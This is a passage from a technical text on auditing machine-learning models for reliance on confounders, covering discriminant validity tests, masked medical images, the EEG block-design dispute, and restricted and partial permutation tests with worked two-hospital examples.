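1. On a separate calibration set, fit a logistic curve from the model's score to each outcome. This is called Platt scaling. The same score might then translate to a 60% chance of good grades and a 95% chance of being white.
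2. On the evaluation set, calculate each person's loss for each outcome.
3. With one permissible outcome, take the difference between the two losses for each person and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the signs and ranked sizes of the differences. With several, rank the losses within each person and average the rank of the impermissible one. Then shuffle the losses within each person many times to see how high that average would be by chance.
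4. If there are several models or impermissible outcomes, use Holm's correction, which makes the cut-offs stricter to allow for the number of tests.

The version of the test for several outcomes is easier to pass than the definition implies. Suppose there are three permissible outcomes, and a model always predicts the impermissible outcome better than one of them and worse than the other two. The impermissible outcome's average rank is 3 out of 4, above the 2.5 expected by chance, so with a large enough sample the test would label the model "discriminant", although it is indiscriminant by the definition.

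Coston's main example is a law-school admissions model, a logistic regression that used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students, and the model passed with a p-value near 0. Race, coded as white or non-white, was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students, and the p-value was near 1. A second model, trained adversarially to hide race, did no better on the test.

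The result for race depended on Platt scaling; without it, both models passed. Scaling removes only some of the effects of base rates, the overall frequencies of the outcomes, although Coston argues that it removes these artifacts and so reveals what the scores can recover about each outcome. About 93% of the students in the data were white, while half had first-year grades above the median. A useless model that gives everyone the average probability would have a log loss of 0.69 for grades but only 0.25 for race, because guessing "white" is usually correct. It would therefore fail too, with a gap of 0.44 between the two losses, compared with 0.50 for Coston's model.

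Family income shows the problem more clearly. The model barely predicted whether a student came from the highest income category, with an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.65 for final grades. But the loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases. Only 8% of applicants were in the highest income category, so a constant guess would have achieved the same 92%. The "indiscriminant" verdict for family income is probably due to the base rate.

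A simple fix would be to measure how much each loss improves on the constant guess. The original model would still look bad on race, because it improves on the guess by about 0.06 more for race than for first-year grades. Its AUC is also higher for race, at 0.89 compared with 0.63 for first-year grades. For the adversarially trained model, the AUC for race was only 0.64, about the same as its 0.65 for bar passage and 0.62 for final grades. The two models therefore differ a good deal, although both had p-values near 1.

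Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used to predict reoffending, on data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, which Coston stresses is a poor measure of crime. The two impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The AUCs were close, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. For age, the p-value was near 1, but base rates may again have contributed, since under-25s were a minority even among the people with the highest scores. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.05 but just above the 0.025 required by Holm's correction, so the test did not establish discriminant validity for race either.

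A correlated but legitimate outcome makes such failures hard to interpret. Coston treated final law-school grades as if they were an impermissible outcome. The model failed, as intended, because it predicts final grades slightly better than the first-year grades it was trained to predict. Final grades average over more courses, so they are probably a less noisy measure of the same ability. This can also happen when the outcome really is impermissible. A good test for depression will also predict anxiety, because the two often occur together. If the clinic records anxiety more accurately than depression, the test may predict anxiety better even though it responds only to signs of depression.

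Passing does not prove that a model avoids the confounder either. The hospital reader relies on the hospital completely, yet it would pass against any impermissible outcome whose link to the hospital was weaker than the disease's, provided the base rates were similar, because it would predict the disease better than that outcome.

### Images without the organ

A negative-control input keeps the real label but removes the signal the model is meant to use. For example, researchers have blacked out the lungs in X-rays to check COVID-19 models, and scrambled text can serve a similar purpose for language models. The control is valid only if the signal is completely removed and the suspected confounder remains.

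In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye, using five versions of each dataset: the full images, the images without the organ of interest, the organ alone, and the last two again with a rectangular box around the organ in place of its exact outline. They then tested every network on every version.

The chest X-rays were the 93,203 images left after filtering PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The networks were trained to detect five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs). When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93 in all five versions. Networks trained and tested without the box containing the lungs still reached at least 0.74 on every condition. A simple model that used only birth year, sex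 and the direction of the X-ray beam scored between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the condition, so the masked images evidently contained more than these three facts.

A radiology resident with five years of experience examined some of the same kinds of images and found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without the lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which stays visible when the lungs are masked, so the mask doesn't remove the intended signal for that condition. Fluid around the lungs can also extend past the edge of a mask. The resident's poor results suggest that such remnants were rarely enough for a person to make a diagnosis, though a network might make better use of them.

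The eye photographs, from an Indian dataset called Chákṣu, gave different results. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly from how much of the disc is taken up by the pale cup inside it.

| Version used for training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Disc only, box | 0.64 |
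| Disc removed, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Disc removed, box | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks performed close to chance, as expected if they rely on the disc. But when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for the glaucoma images alone, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the network trained only on the disc to 1.0. This network was responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Removing the disc could not have revealed this, because the misleading cue was inside the removed region. A null result on masked images can therefore provide evidence only about confounders outside the mask.

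The experiment also shows how a mask can leak information. A blacked-out area in the shape of an optic disc reveals the disc's size, and one in the shape of two lungs may reveal an enlarged heart between them. Boxes remove the outline but still vary in size and position from patient to patient. Using a box of the same size and position on every image would avoid this but would hide more of the background.

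Masks also create images unlike any the network has seen. Networks trained on full chest X-rays scored near or below chance for three of the five conditions when given only the lungs. They might have ignored the lungs, or the sharp black edges might have disrupted their processing. Retraining on masked images avoids this problem but produces a new network, so the result again shows only that the signal is available in the images, not that the original network relies on it.

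The most persuasive result from PadChest avoids both difficulties. For all five conditions, the networks trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. Unfamiliar inputs could easily make a network perform worse, but they would be unlikely to give it a high AUC unless the background contained useful information. This is good evidence that these networks used something outside the lung masks, but it doesn't identify what. SHAP, which covers patches of an image and measures the effect on the output, highlighted pacemakers in some images of enlarged hearts, but in others it highlighted the edges of the picture for no apparent reason.

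A positive result can also mean that the model has found real signs of disease outside the removed region. Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work by Hemelings and colleagues, whose networks still detected glaucoma well when the optic disc was removed from the photographs. Glaucoma damages nerve fibers across the retina, so the rest of the photograph may contain real signs of the disease. Before calling such a result a shortcut, the auditor has to know that the remaining region is medically irrelevant.

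### Brain recordings and the time of day

A long dispute about brain recordings has involved both kinds of control. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs from 40 classes of object while recording their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. They trained a network to identify the class from the recording, and it was correct 82.9% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing. However, they showed all 50 photographs of a class in a single 25-second block, then divided the recordings from each block between the training and test data. EEG signals drift, so recordings made close together are similar whatever the person is looking at. A network could therefore get the class right by identifying the block, without using the brain's response to the photograph.

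Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, argued that this had happened. Using the original data, they identified the class with 92.9% accuracy from a single millisecond of signal, chosen at random from the time the photograph was on the screen. When they trained on five people and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to about 3%.

They then made new recordings of one person, with the photographs in random order. Every classifier performed at chance on the true classes. Next they gave each block an arbitrary label, although its photographs came from many classes. This is strictly a control label, because it is determined by the time of recording and not by the photographs. On unfiltered data, the best classifiers predicted the block labels almost perfectly.

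The original team replied in Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*. They conceded that slow drift had inflated the 2017 result because they had inadvertently used unfiltered data. After they removed the low frequencies, their best network still reached about 50% accuracy. They also used the ten-second blank screens between blocks as a control. If drift were responsible, a network should assign each blank recording to the class shown just before or just after it. The networks did so between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time, against a chance rate of 5%.

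Palazzo and colleagues blamed the other team's result on its recording sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes without reported breaks, compared with about four minutes in the original study. They argued that bored participants would stop attending to the photographs, leaving little in the signal except drift. They also objected to training a separate network for each person, because drift differs between people and pooling their data should make it harder to exploit. The table shows their results for separate and pooled training. Chance is 2.5%, except in their own random-order recordings, where a guess at the block label would be right 5% of the time because there were only 20 blocks.

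| Data and network | Photographs grouped by class, true labels | Random order, arbitrary block labels |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one person at a time | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, same type of network, one person at a time | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, same type of network, people pooled | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, their own best network, people pooled | 40.5% | 15.8% |

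In their own data, the control label was harder to decode than the true classes, but the networks still got it right three to four times as often as chance. The remaining difference may not be a response to the photographs, because the original study had four sessions with ten classes in each, and recognizing the session would narrow 40 options to ten. The random-order recordings came from a single session, so they offered no such help. The blank-screen test is not decisive either, because a network trained on recordings of people viewing photographs may not work on recordings of people viewing a blank screen. The same objection applies to masked X-rays.

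In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG from ten watermelons for over an hour each, so the data contained no brain activity. They then cut up the recordings and labeled the segments as if the watermelons had taken part in the 2017 experiment. A simple network predicted the photograph class assigned to each segment with 88.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 69.8% on recordings from people who had been listening to speech and had seen none of the photographs.

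They repeated the exercise with the designs of two other well-known experiments, one on emotion and one on attention to sounds. Accuracy for the watermelons was again high, at 88.7% and 82.7%. It fell to 24.7% and 50.0%, almost exactly the chance levels of 25% and 50%, when no block contributed to both the training and the test data. They couldn't run this check on the 40-class design because each class has only one block.

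The watermelon recordings show that this design can produce a high score without any response to the photographs. Xu and colleagues also decoded the labels in every frequency band, which weakens the argument that filtering removes the problem. But their main results came from training on one subject at a time, with long continuous recordings, so they do not directly address the points about pooling and breaks. It remains uncertain how much of the 50% in the filtered data is real. A better experiment would show the same person each class in several separate blocks and hold out whole blocks for testing. Testing on a new person is also a safeguard, but a failure there is ambiguous because people's brain signals differ.

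The critics have the stronger case about the design. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a review of leakage in machine learning, cites the 2017 study as an example of data collection that leaks information into the test set. The same concern has since come up in other tasks. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a network that identified handwritten letters from EEG tended to confuse neighbors in the alphabet, such as f and g. These letters would have been close together in time if the participants wrote the alphabet in order, and they do not look especially alike.

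### A null distribution from many control labels

An auditor with only one control label gets one AUC and can't easily tell how typical it is. With many control labels, the auditor could build an empirical null distribution, much as drug-safety researchers use many negative controls to calibrate p-values. The auditor would train the same type of network on each control label and count how many AUCs were at least as high as the AUC for the real diagnosis. The auditor would then calculate the p-value with the permutation-test formula, using control labels in place of shuffles, so a p-value of 0.05 would require at least 19 control labels.

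The beer and bean labels provide a first baseline for comparison. If a network trained on the same knee X-rays predicted a new disease with an AUC of 0.70, that result would be unimpressive given the AUC of 0.73 for beer. But two labels are far too few to form a distribution of baseline AUCs, and both come from questions about diet.

The closest existing example of a larger set is in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025). (Siskind was also one of the critics in the dispute over blocks.) The paper examines an EEG dataset in which ten people each saw the same 72 photographs, from six categories, 72 times. Of 19 papers that used the dataset, 18 appeared to have put responses to the same photograph in both the training and the test data, so a network could learn to recognize individual photographs without learning anything general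 about the categories.

Kilgallen and colleagues tested each trained network on new responses to familiar photographs and on responses to photographs it had not seen. Testing on familiar photographs, the usual method, overestimated accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%, and the overestimate was larger for more accurate networks. They then regrouped the photographs into "pseudocategories" with no meaningful distinction between them. Every type of network could decode these pseudocategories too when the test data contained familiar photographs. Because 72 photographs can be divided into six groups in an enormous number of ways, this method could supply a very large number of control labels, all sharing the confounder of photograph identity.

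For medical images, useful control labels are harder to find. The p-value is valid only if the real diagnosis would behave like one more control label when the intended signal contributes nothing. The control labels must therefore be linked to the confounder in the same way and about as strongly as the diagnosis is. In the two-hospital example, if bus travel had been 30% at A and 25% at B, a network trained to predict it would reach an AUC of only 0.53. Compared with labels like this, the hospital reader's AUC of 0.70 for the disease would look like evidence that it had detected the disease itself. Labels with much stronger links to the hospital, such as the patient's home district, could instead hide a real signal.

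The labels also need to be reasonably independent of each other. Forty answers from one dietary questionnaire might all reflect the same few differences between clinics, and would then provide little more evidence than one answer. Each network needs the same amount of training data and a similar share of positive cases, since an AUC based on few positives is very noisy. If each patient contributes several images and the diagnosis is the same for all of them, each control label should also be the same across that patient's images.

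An auditor who knows the confounder can make labels that a model should be able to predict only from that confounder. For example, if hospital A has 400 positive diagnoses and hospital B has 100, shuffling the diagnoses among the patients within each hospital preserves those counts. The labels are then as strongly linked to the hospital as before, but they no longer depend on the patients' lungs. However, the shuffled labels reproduce only the confounders that the auditor has named, whereas a label such as beer drinking may also be associated with confounders that nobody has recorded.

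## Shuffling labels within levels of the confounder

Auditors can also shuffle the diagnoses within each hospital and compare how well the model predicts the real and shuffled diagnoses. If it predicts the real ones better, its predictions must contain information that the hospital alone does not provide. The shuffled results do not measure how much the model relies on the confounder, though researchers have tried to use them that way.

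### The procedure

The simplest version of this restricted permutation test needs only a finished model and test patients who were not in its training data:

1. Compute the AUC from the patients' true labels and the model's scores.
2. Shuffle the labels among the patients at Hospital A, and separately among those at Hospital B. Leave the scores and images where they are.
3. Compute the AUC again with the shuffled labels.
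4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m shuffles, and count the number b with an AUC at least as high as the original. The p-value is again (1 + b) / (1 + m).

Each shuffle preserves the number of diseased patients at each hospital, so it preserves the association between hospital and label. It also preserves the hospital's associations with the images and the scores, because only the labels move. It destroys the association between scores and labels among patients at the same hospital. An ordinary shuffle would also destroy the association between hospital and label.

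The null hypothesis is that the score Ŷ and the label Y are conditionally independent given the hospital C. In other words, once we know which hospital a patient attended, the score tells us nothing more about whether they have the disease. If this is true and the patients are independent draws, the labels within a hospital are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the false-positive rate then stays at or below the chosen cut-off, whatever the distribution of the data and whatever test statistic the auditor picks in advance. (The same principle applies whenever the null hypothesis makes order irrelevant, even the order of questions in a benchmark.)

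The hospital reader gives all patients at the same hospital the same score, so shuffling labels within A and within B doesn't change the AUC. All 999 shuffles return an AUC of exactly 0.70, so the p-value is 1,000/1,000 = 1, whereas the ordinary permutation test gave 0.001 for the same model. The restricted test correctly provides no evidence that the hospital reader detects anything beyond the hospital.

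### Shuffling before training

An auditor can also shuffle the labels before training. In each repetition, the auditor shuffles the training and test labels within each hospital, trains a new model on the shuffled training labels, and scores it on the shuffled test labels. With 999 shuffles, this takes 999 training runs, which is practical for a logistic regression but rarely for a large network.

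Shuffling only the test labels tests the scores of one trained model, while shuffling before training tests whether the training procedure can find anything in the images that predicts the label beyond the hospital. The results can differ a lot, for example when the original network ignores the hospital even though it is easy to recognize from the images. New networks trained on the shuffled data will learn to recognize the hospital, because it is the best remaining clue to the labels, and will reach an AUC of about 0.70. Like the networks that learned to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays, they show that a confounder is available, but not that the original network used it.

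### Brain scans and walking recordings

Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, appear to have been the first to use restricted permutations to test predictive models. In one experiment, they used brain scans to predict people's scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test used to assess dementia. To make sex a confounder, they chose training samples of 100 people in which men had higher scores, then tested the models on 200 people drawn from a pool in which scores were unrelated to sex. In the other, they predicted the age of healthy people scanned at two hospitals, and chose training samples in which the people from one hospital were older.

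They shuffled the scores within each sex, and the ages within each hospital, in both the training and the test data. They retrained the models and compared the prediction errors over 500 arrangements of the labels, including the true one. With the true labels, a model that used only the scans had a mean squared error of 8.0 for the examination scores, compared with about 11 for always guessing the average. For age, the error was 30, or about five and a half years off, compared with about 66 for guessing the average. These models and three variants designed to deal with the confounder all predicted better with the true labels than with labels shuffled this way (p < 0.05).

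These results are good evidence that the scans contained information beyond sex or hospital. They don't show that the models for examination scores had detected signs of dementia, because age was also correlated with the scores in the wider group of 400 people, and the researchers had not shuffled within age groups. The confounder also did harm even when models passed the test. All the models were less accurate than the same models trained on unbiased samples. The scan-only models' errors also shifted in the direction of the bias, with predictions becoming relatively more accurate for women with low scores and men with high ones.

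Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, ran the test on simulated data, where the right answer is known. In one example, the features reflected both the disease and a confounder strongly correlated with it. The AUC was about 0.98 and the shuffled AUCs were centred near 0.9, so the confounder alone could account for most of the performance, but the test still detected additional disease signal (p < 0.0001). In another example, the features reflected only the confounder. The AUC was still about 0.75, but the test did not detect any additional disease signal (p = 0.59).

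Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, then applied the retraining version to a phone study of Parkinson's disease. Participants walked for 30 seconds while their phones recorded the motion. Those with the disease were usually older than those without it, and a larger share of them were women. The researchers shuffled the diagnoses within six groups defined by sex and three age bands. A logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, both had AUCs above 0.81 on 331 people with Parkinson's and 1,255 without. The shuffled AUCs were centred around 0.7, roughly nine standard deviations below the observed ones, so the classifiers were clearly using information in how people walked beyond their sex and age band.

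The researchers also drew a more ambitious conclusion. They treated the average shuffled AUC as a measure of how much "confounding signal" a classifier had learned, and tested whether it differed from 0.5. (Averaging over more shuffles would make even a trivial shift significant, so they used the number of test cases in place of the number of shuffles when calculating the standard error.) Both classifiers had p-values below 10⁻¹⁶. They then estimated an "unconfounded" AUC with the formula

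(observed AUC − restricted average) × (ordinary spread / restricted spread) + 0.5,

where the spreads are the standard deviations of the AUCs from ordinary and restricted shuffles. This gave about 0.66.

They used the same measure to check two methods for removing confounding. When they selected a subset of people matched on age and sex, the restricted average fell to 0.5, and they concluded that matching had stopped the classifiers from learning the confounding signal. When they instead gave more weight to people whose age and sex were unusual for their diagnosis, the average fell but stayed above 0.5.

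### Why the shift does not measure reliance

In the two-hospital example, a model that detects the disease perfectly and ignores the hospital gives the 500 diseased patients a score of 1 and the 1,500 healthy patients a score of 0, so its AUC is 1.00. After a restricted shuffle, 400 patients at A carry the label "diseased", and on average 40% of them really have the disease. At B, 100 patients carry the label, and on average 10% of them have the disease. So on average 160 + 10 = 170 of the 500 patients labelled diseased, or 34%, have a score of 1. The other 330 diseased patients are among the 1,500 labelled healthy, so 22% of that group have a score of 1. When a model gives only the scores 0 and 1, its AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, so the average AUC after the shuffle is 0.56.

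A model that ignores the hospital therefore has a restricted average above 0.50. With 2,000 test patients, the 2018 test would indicate with near certainty that this model had learned the confounding signal. The formula for the "unconfounded" AUC would give 0.955, although the model is perfect within both hospitals. For the hospital reader, the formula gives no answer because the shuffled AUCs do not vary, which makes the calculation zero divided by zero.

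In 2019, Chaibub Neto and colleagues explained the shift with a theorem, correcting their own earlier proposal. Let Y* be the shuffled label, and let C be 1 for Hospital A and 0 for Hospital B. The theorem concerns covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. They state it for an input feature, but it applies equally to a model's score:

E[Cov(Ŷ, Y*)] = Cov(Ŷ, C) × Cov(Y, C) / Var(C).

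With two hospitals, each patient's label averages 0.4 at A and 0.1 at B over all the shuffles. The expected covariance between scores and shuffled labels is therefore the covariance between scores and these averages, which are the hospitals' disease rates. The rates equal 0.1 + 0.3C, so this covariance is 0.3 × Cov(Ŷ, C). The 0.3 equals Cov(Y, C) / Var(C), which is 0.075 / 0.25.

For the perfect disease reader, the scores equal the labels, so Cov(Ŷ, C) is also 0.075 and the expected covariance is 0.3 × 0.075 = 0.0225. Dividing by the variance of the labels, 0.1875, gives 0.12, which is the difference between 34% and 22%. If the hospital reader's scores are 1 at A and 0 at B, Cov(Ŷ, C) is 0.25. The same steps give a difference of 0.40 and an AUC of 0.70.

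The theorem shows two reasons why the shift is a poor measure of reliance. The first is that Cov(Ŷ, C) includes every association between the scores and the hospital, even the one that a good disease detector produces when disease rates differ between hospitals. Chaibub Neto and colleagues give the shift for a simple linear model with all variables scaled to variance 1. It equals uw + vw², where u is the confounder's direct effect on the feature, v is the disease's effect on the feature, and w is the confounder's effect on the disease. Only the uw term comes from the confounder's direct effect. In one of their simulations u was zero, but the shuffled correlations were still centred away from zero, at about 0.08 according to their formula.

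They still consider the measure safe for tasks that are only about association, such as computer vision. That exception does not help an auditor testing for reliance, because the perfect disease reader could just as well be a vision model.

The second reason is that Cov(Y, C) can be zero even when a model relies completely on the confounder. If both hospitals had a disease rate of 25%, the restricted shuffles would give an average AUC of 0.50 for every model, including the hospital reader. In the Parkinson's example, matching had removed the association between the disease and the six groups, so the shuffled AUCs would have been centred on 0.5 whether or not the classifiers responded to age. The result shows that the matched data were balanced, but provides little evidence about what the classifiers used.

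### What the test can show

The p-value still has its original meaning. The table adds a third model, the combined reader, which ranks every patient at hospital A above every patient at hospital B and, within each hospital, ranks diseased patients above healthy ones.

| Model | Observed AUC | Average after restricted shuffles | p-value, 999 shuffles | Relies on the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
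| Hospital reader | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Perfect disease reader | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.001 | No |
| Combined reader | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.001 | Yes |

The p-values correctly separate the models that detect something beyond the hospital from the one that doesn't. But they don't separate the model that ignores the hospital from the combined reader, which would misrank many patients wherever the disease rates were different. A small p-value is evidence of signal beyond the named confounder, but it doesn't show that the model avoids that confounder or that the extra signal comes from the disease. For example, a model that detects the portable scanners used for the sickest patients could get a small p-value even when labels are shuffled within each hospital.

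A large p-value is a serious warning about the model if the test set is large and the observed AUC is close to the restricted average, as for the hospital reader. In a small test set, a large p-value may only reflect low power.

### The Confounding Index

Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu (2019), in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems*, found the problem with the 2018 measure through simulations. They generated data in which a second variable was associated with the label, but its two values could not be distinguished from the features, so no classifier could have used it. The average restricted AUC still rose steadily as the association with the label became stronger, and the test for confounding eventually gave false positives. Chaibub Neto's simulations did not reveal this because, in the datasets without confounding, the second variable was unrelated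 to both the label and the features.

When the association is strong, restricted shuffling barely changes the labels. Suppose there are equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, with 95% of the diseased at A and 95% of the healthy at B. On average, 90.5% of patients keep their true label after a restricted shuffle, so even a classifier that detects the disease perfectly would have a restricted average of 0.905. Ferrari and colleagues also found that the measure rose when they made the disease easier to detect and kept the confounder's strength fixed. It should fall, because a confounder is less useful to a classifier when the disease is easy to detect.

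Their alternative, the Confounding Index, requires training the classifier many times. The strength of the association between confounder and label in the training data, b, varies from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each trained classifier is then scored on two test sets. If the training data link the disease to Hospital A, the favourable test set has diseased patients only from A and healthy patients only from B, and the unfavourable one has the reverse. A classifier that ignores the hospital should do equally well on both. The index averages the gap over all values of b:

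Φ = ∫₀¹ [AUC on favourable set − AUC on unfavourable set] db.

The researchers repeat this with the disease linked to Hospital B in training, and take the larger of the two values. As b increases, the favourable AUC should never fall and the unfavourable AUC should never rise, apart from noise. If only one direction meets this condition, they use its value. If neither does, the index is undefined, probably because the samples differ on some other confounder. The index would be 0 for a training procedure that always produced the perfect disease reader, and 1 for a procedure that produced the hospital reader whenever there was any association.

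Ferrari and colleagues calculated the index for a logistic regression that distinguished autistic people from controls using 296 measurements from brain scans, drawn from a collection of 2,226 people at 40 sites. The index was 0.54 for site, 0.43 for sex and 0.01 for handedness, with estimated errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. For age, it grew with the age gap between the groups being compared and exceeded 0.6 at 11 years. The result for site illustrates the difference between availability and use. A logistic regression could tell two sites apart with an AUC of 0.99, but the index was far below 1 because a weak association with site in the training data only partly biased the autism classifier.

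The researchers suggest that many studies have excluded left-handed people without good reason. They may be right, but the index of 0.01 applies only to these measurements and this type of classifier.

The index avoids the false positives of the earlier measure, but it cannot show whether a finished model relies on the hospital. It measures how easily a confounder can mislead a training procedure, averaged over strengths of association that may never occur in practice. It also needs enough people with every combination of label and confounder, matched on all the other important confounders. To calculate the index for sex, the researchers had to match people on IQ, site and age, which left only about 150 people.

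### Continuous confounders and small groups

Restricted shuffling needs patients who share a value of the confounder. If the confounder is exact age, hardly any do, so there is nothing to shuffle and the p-value is 1 for any model. A more sophisticated test cannot fully solve this. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the confounder is continuous, any test that keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every possible distribution of the data also has at most 5% power. The auditor therefore has to assume something about the data, such as that patients of nearly the same age have nearly the same distribution of scores.

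With that assumption, an auditor can shuffle labels within age bands. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the false-positive rate is then at most

α + L × h × √(2n),

where α is the cut-off, h is the width of the bands, n is the number of patients, and L limits how quickly the distribution of scores can change with age. With 2,000 patients and a modest L of 0.01 per year, keeping the second term below 0.05 would require age bands about one month wide. This is a worst-case bound, and wider bands will often be adequate. But bands that are safe in a small study may not be safe in a large one, because a larger sample can detect the small age differences that remain within each band.

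Chaibub Neto and colleagues compared different age bands in the Parkinson's data. With only two, 18–58 and 59–99, the shuffled AUCs were much lower than with three or more, because much of the association between age and disease was within the bands, where shuffling removes it. A fourth band raised the AUCs slightly more, and a fifth made no difference. Bands that are too wide make the test too easy to pass, since a model that only recognizes age can still predict who has Parkinson's within a band. Trying several widths is a sensible check, although a stable result does not guarantee that the bands are narrow enough. Another approach is to keep the exact ages and give more weight to permutations that swap labels between patients of similar ages.

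An auditor can handle several confounders by combining them into one, as the Parkinson's study did with age and sex, but the number of groups grows quickly. Forty sites, two sexes and five age bands make 400 groups, so a test set of 2,000 patients would average five per group. Many groups would contain only healthy patients, so shuffling labels within them would change nothing.

Small groups reduce power but do not cause false positives. If only four groups contain both labels, and each has one diseased and one healthy patient, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements of the labels, so even a perfect model cannot get an exact p-value below 1/16, or about 0.06. If the confounder coincides completely with the diagnosis, shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is always 1. Merging groups increases power but reintroduces some of the confounding.

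### Several records from one person

When patients have several X-rays each, shuffling the labels of individual images usually makes the p-value too small. The auditor should instead shuffle the diagnoses among patients at the same hospital and give all of a patient's images the same shuffled label. If sicker patients tend to have more X-rays, the number of X-rays is another potential confounder, and the auditor should shuffle only among patients at the same hospital who have similar numbers of X-rays.

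A more serious problem arises when records from the same person are in both the training and the test data. Ferrari and colleagues note that classifiers trained on sensor data can learn to identify the person, because this is easier than recognizing the disease. Such a classifier can identify someone from the training data and output their diagnosis. Its scores will then match the test labels even among people of the same age and sex, so shuffling only the test labels would give a small p-value even though the classifier has not learned to detect the disease.

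Shuffling labels within each person would not help if a person's diagnosis never changes. The auditor would need to shuffle the diagnoses among people before training and use each person's new label for all of their records in both the training and test data. The retrained classifiers could still benefit from recognizing people, so the shuffled AUCs would rise along with the original one. It is simpler to put all of a person's records in either the training or the test data.

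## Testing whether predictions depend on the confounder once the label is known

Restricted permutation gives small p-values both to a model that ignores the hospital and to one that combines the hospital with signs of disease. To tell them apart, an auditor can instead shuffle the hospitals among patients with the same diagnosis. If a model responds only to whether a patient has the disease, its scores for diseased patients should have similar distributions at Hospital A and Hospital B.

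### Three null hypotheses

An auditor who has the predictions Ŷ, the labels Y and the confounder C can test at least three hypotheses:

1. Ŷ is independent of C. The predictions carry no information about the hospital.
2. Ŷ is independent of C given Y. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the predictions carry no information about the hospital. In symbols, P(Ŷ, C | Y) = P(Ŷ | Y) × P(C | Y). Spisak calls the test of this hypothesis the partial confounder test.
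3. Ŷ is independent of Y given C. Among patients at the same hospital, the predictions carry no information about the diagnosis. This is the null hypothesis of the full confounder test, and restricted permutation is one way to run it.

The table shows which hypotheses are true for the three models from the two-hospital example.

| Model | Ŷ independent of C | Ŷ independent of C given Y | Ŷ independent of Y given C |
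|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital reader | False | False | True |
| Perfect disease reader | False | True | False |
| Combined reader | False | False | False |

The first hypothesis is false for all three models, because even the model that detects disease perfectly flags more patients at the hospital where disease is more common. The second is true only for the model that ignores the hospital.

To run the partial confounder test on these data, the auditor shuffles the hospital names among the 500 diseased patients, and separately among the 1,500 healthy ones. A suitable test statistic is R², the share of the variance in the scores that the hospital accounts for. The shuffle leaves the perfect disease reader's R² unchanged at 0.12, so its p-value is 1. The hospital reader's R² falls from 1.00 to about 0.01. If the combined reader gives diseased and healthy patients scores of 4 and 3 at A, and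 2 and 1 at B, its R² falls from 0.89 to about 0.05. With 999 shuffles, the hospital reader and the combined reader each get a p-value of 0.001.

The two confounder tests have opposite null hypotheses. A developer hopes for a small p-value in the full test, which is evidence that the model detects something beyond the confounder, but a large p-value in the partial test. Large p-values are easy to get with a small test set, so the auditor should also report the partial test's power.

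### Why a continuous label is harder

Shuffling within levels of the label is exact when the label has only a few values. But many models predict a number, such as a person's age or score on a cognitive test. Shuffling then has the same problem as restricted permutation when the confounder is exact age.

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can fully overcome this: with a continuous variable held fixed, a test that is valid at the 5% level for every distribution has at most 5% power. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which for the partial confounder test runs as follows:

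1. Suppose that the predictions really do depend on the confounder given the label. Draw an enormous population of M people from this distribution. Because the label is continuous, no two of them share a value.
2. Within this finite population, the label identifies the person, and so determines both the prediction and the confounder. Once the label is known, the confounder adds nothing, so the null hypothesis is true.
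3. Now sample n people from the population, allowing repeats. A valid test must reject the null hypothesis for at most 5% of such samples.
4. Unless someone appears twice, the sample looks exactly like n fresh draws from the original distribution. The chance of a repeat is at most n(n − 1)/2M, which is about 0.0005 for 1,000 people from a population of a billion.
5. The test therefore rejects with probability at most 5.05% on the original distribution, where it ought to reject. A larger M brings this as close to 5% as we like.

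The proof depends on a null hypothesis that allows the prediction and the confounder to jump by any amount between neighboring label values. If auditors assume that no such jumps occur, they can shuffle within narrow bands of the label, as they can within age bands in restricted permutation.

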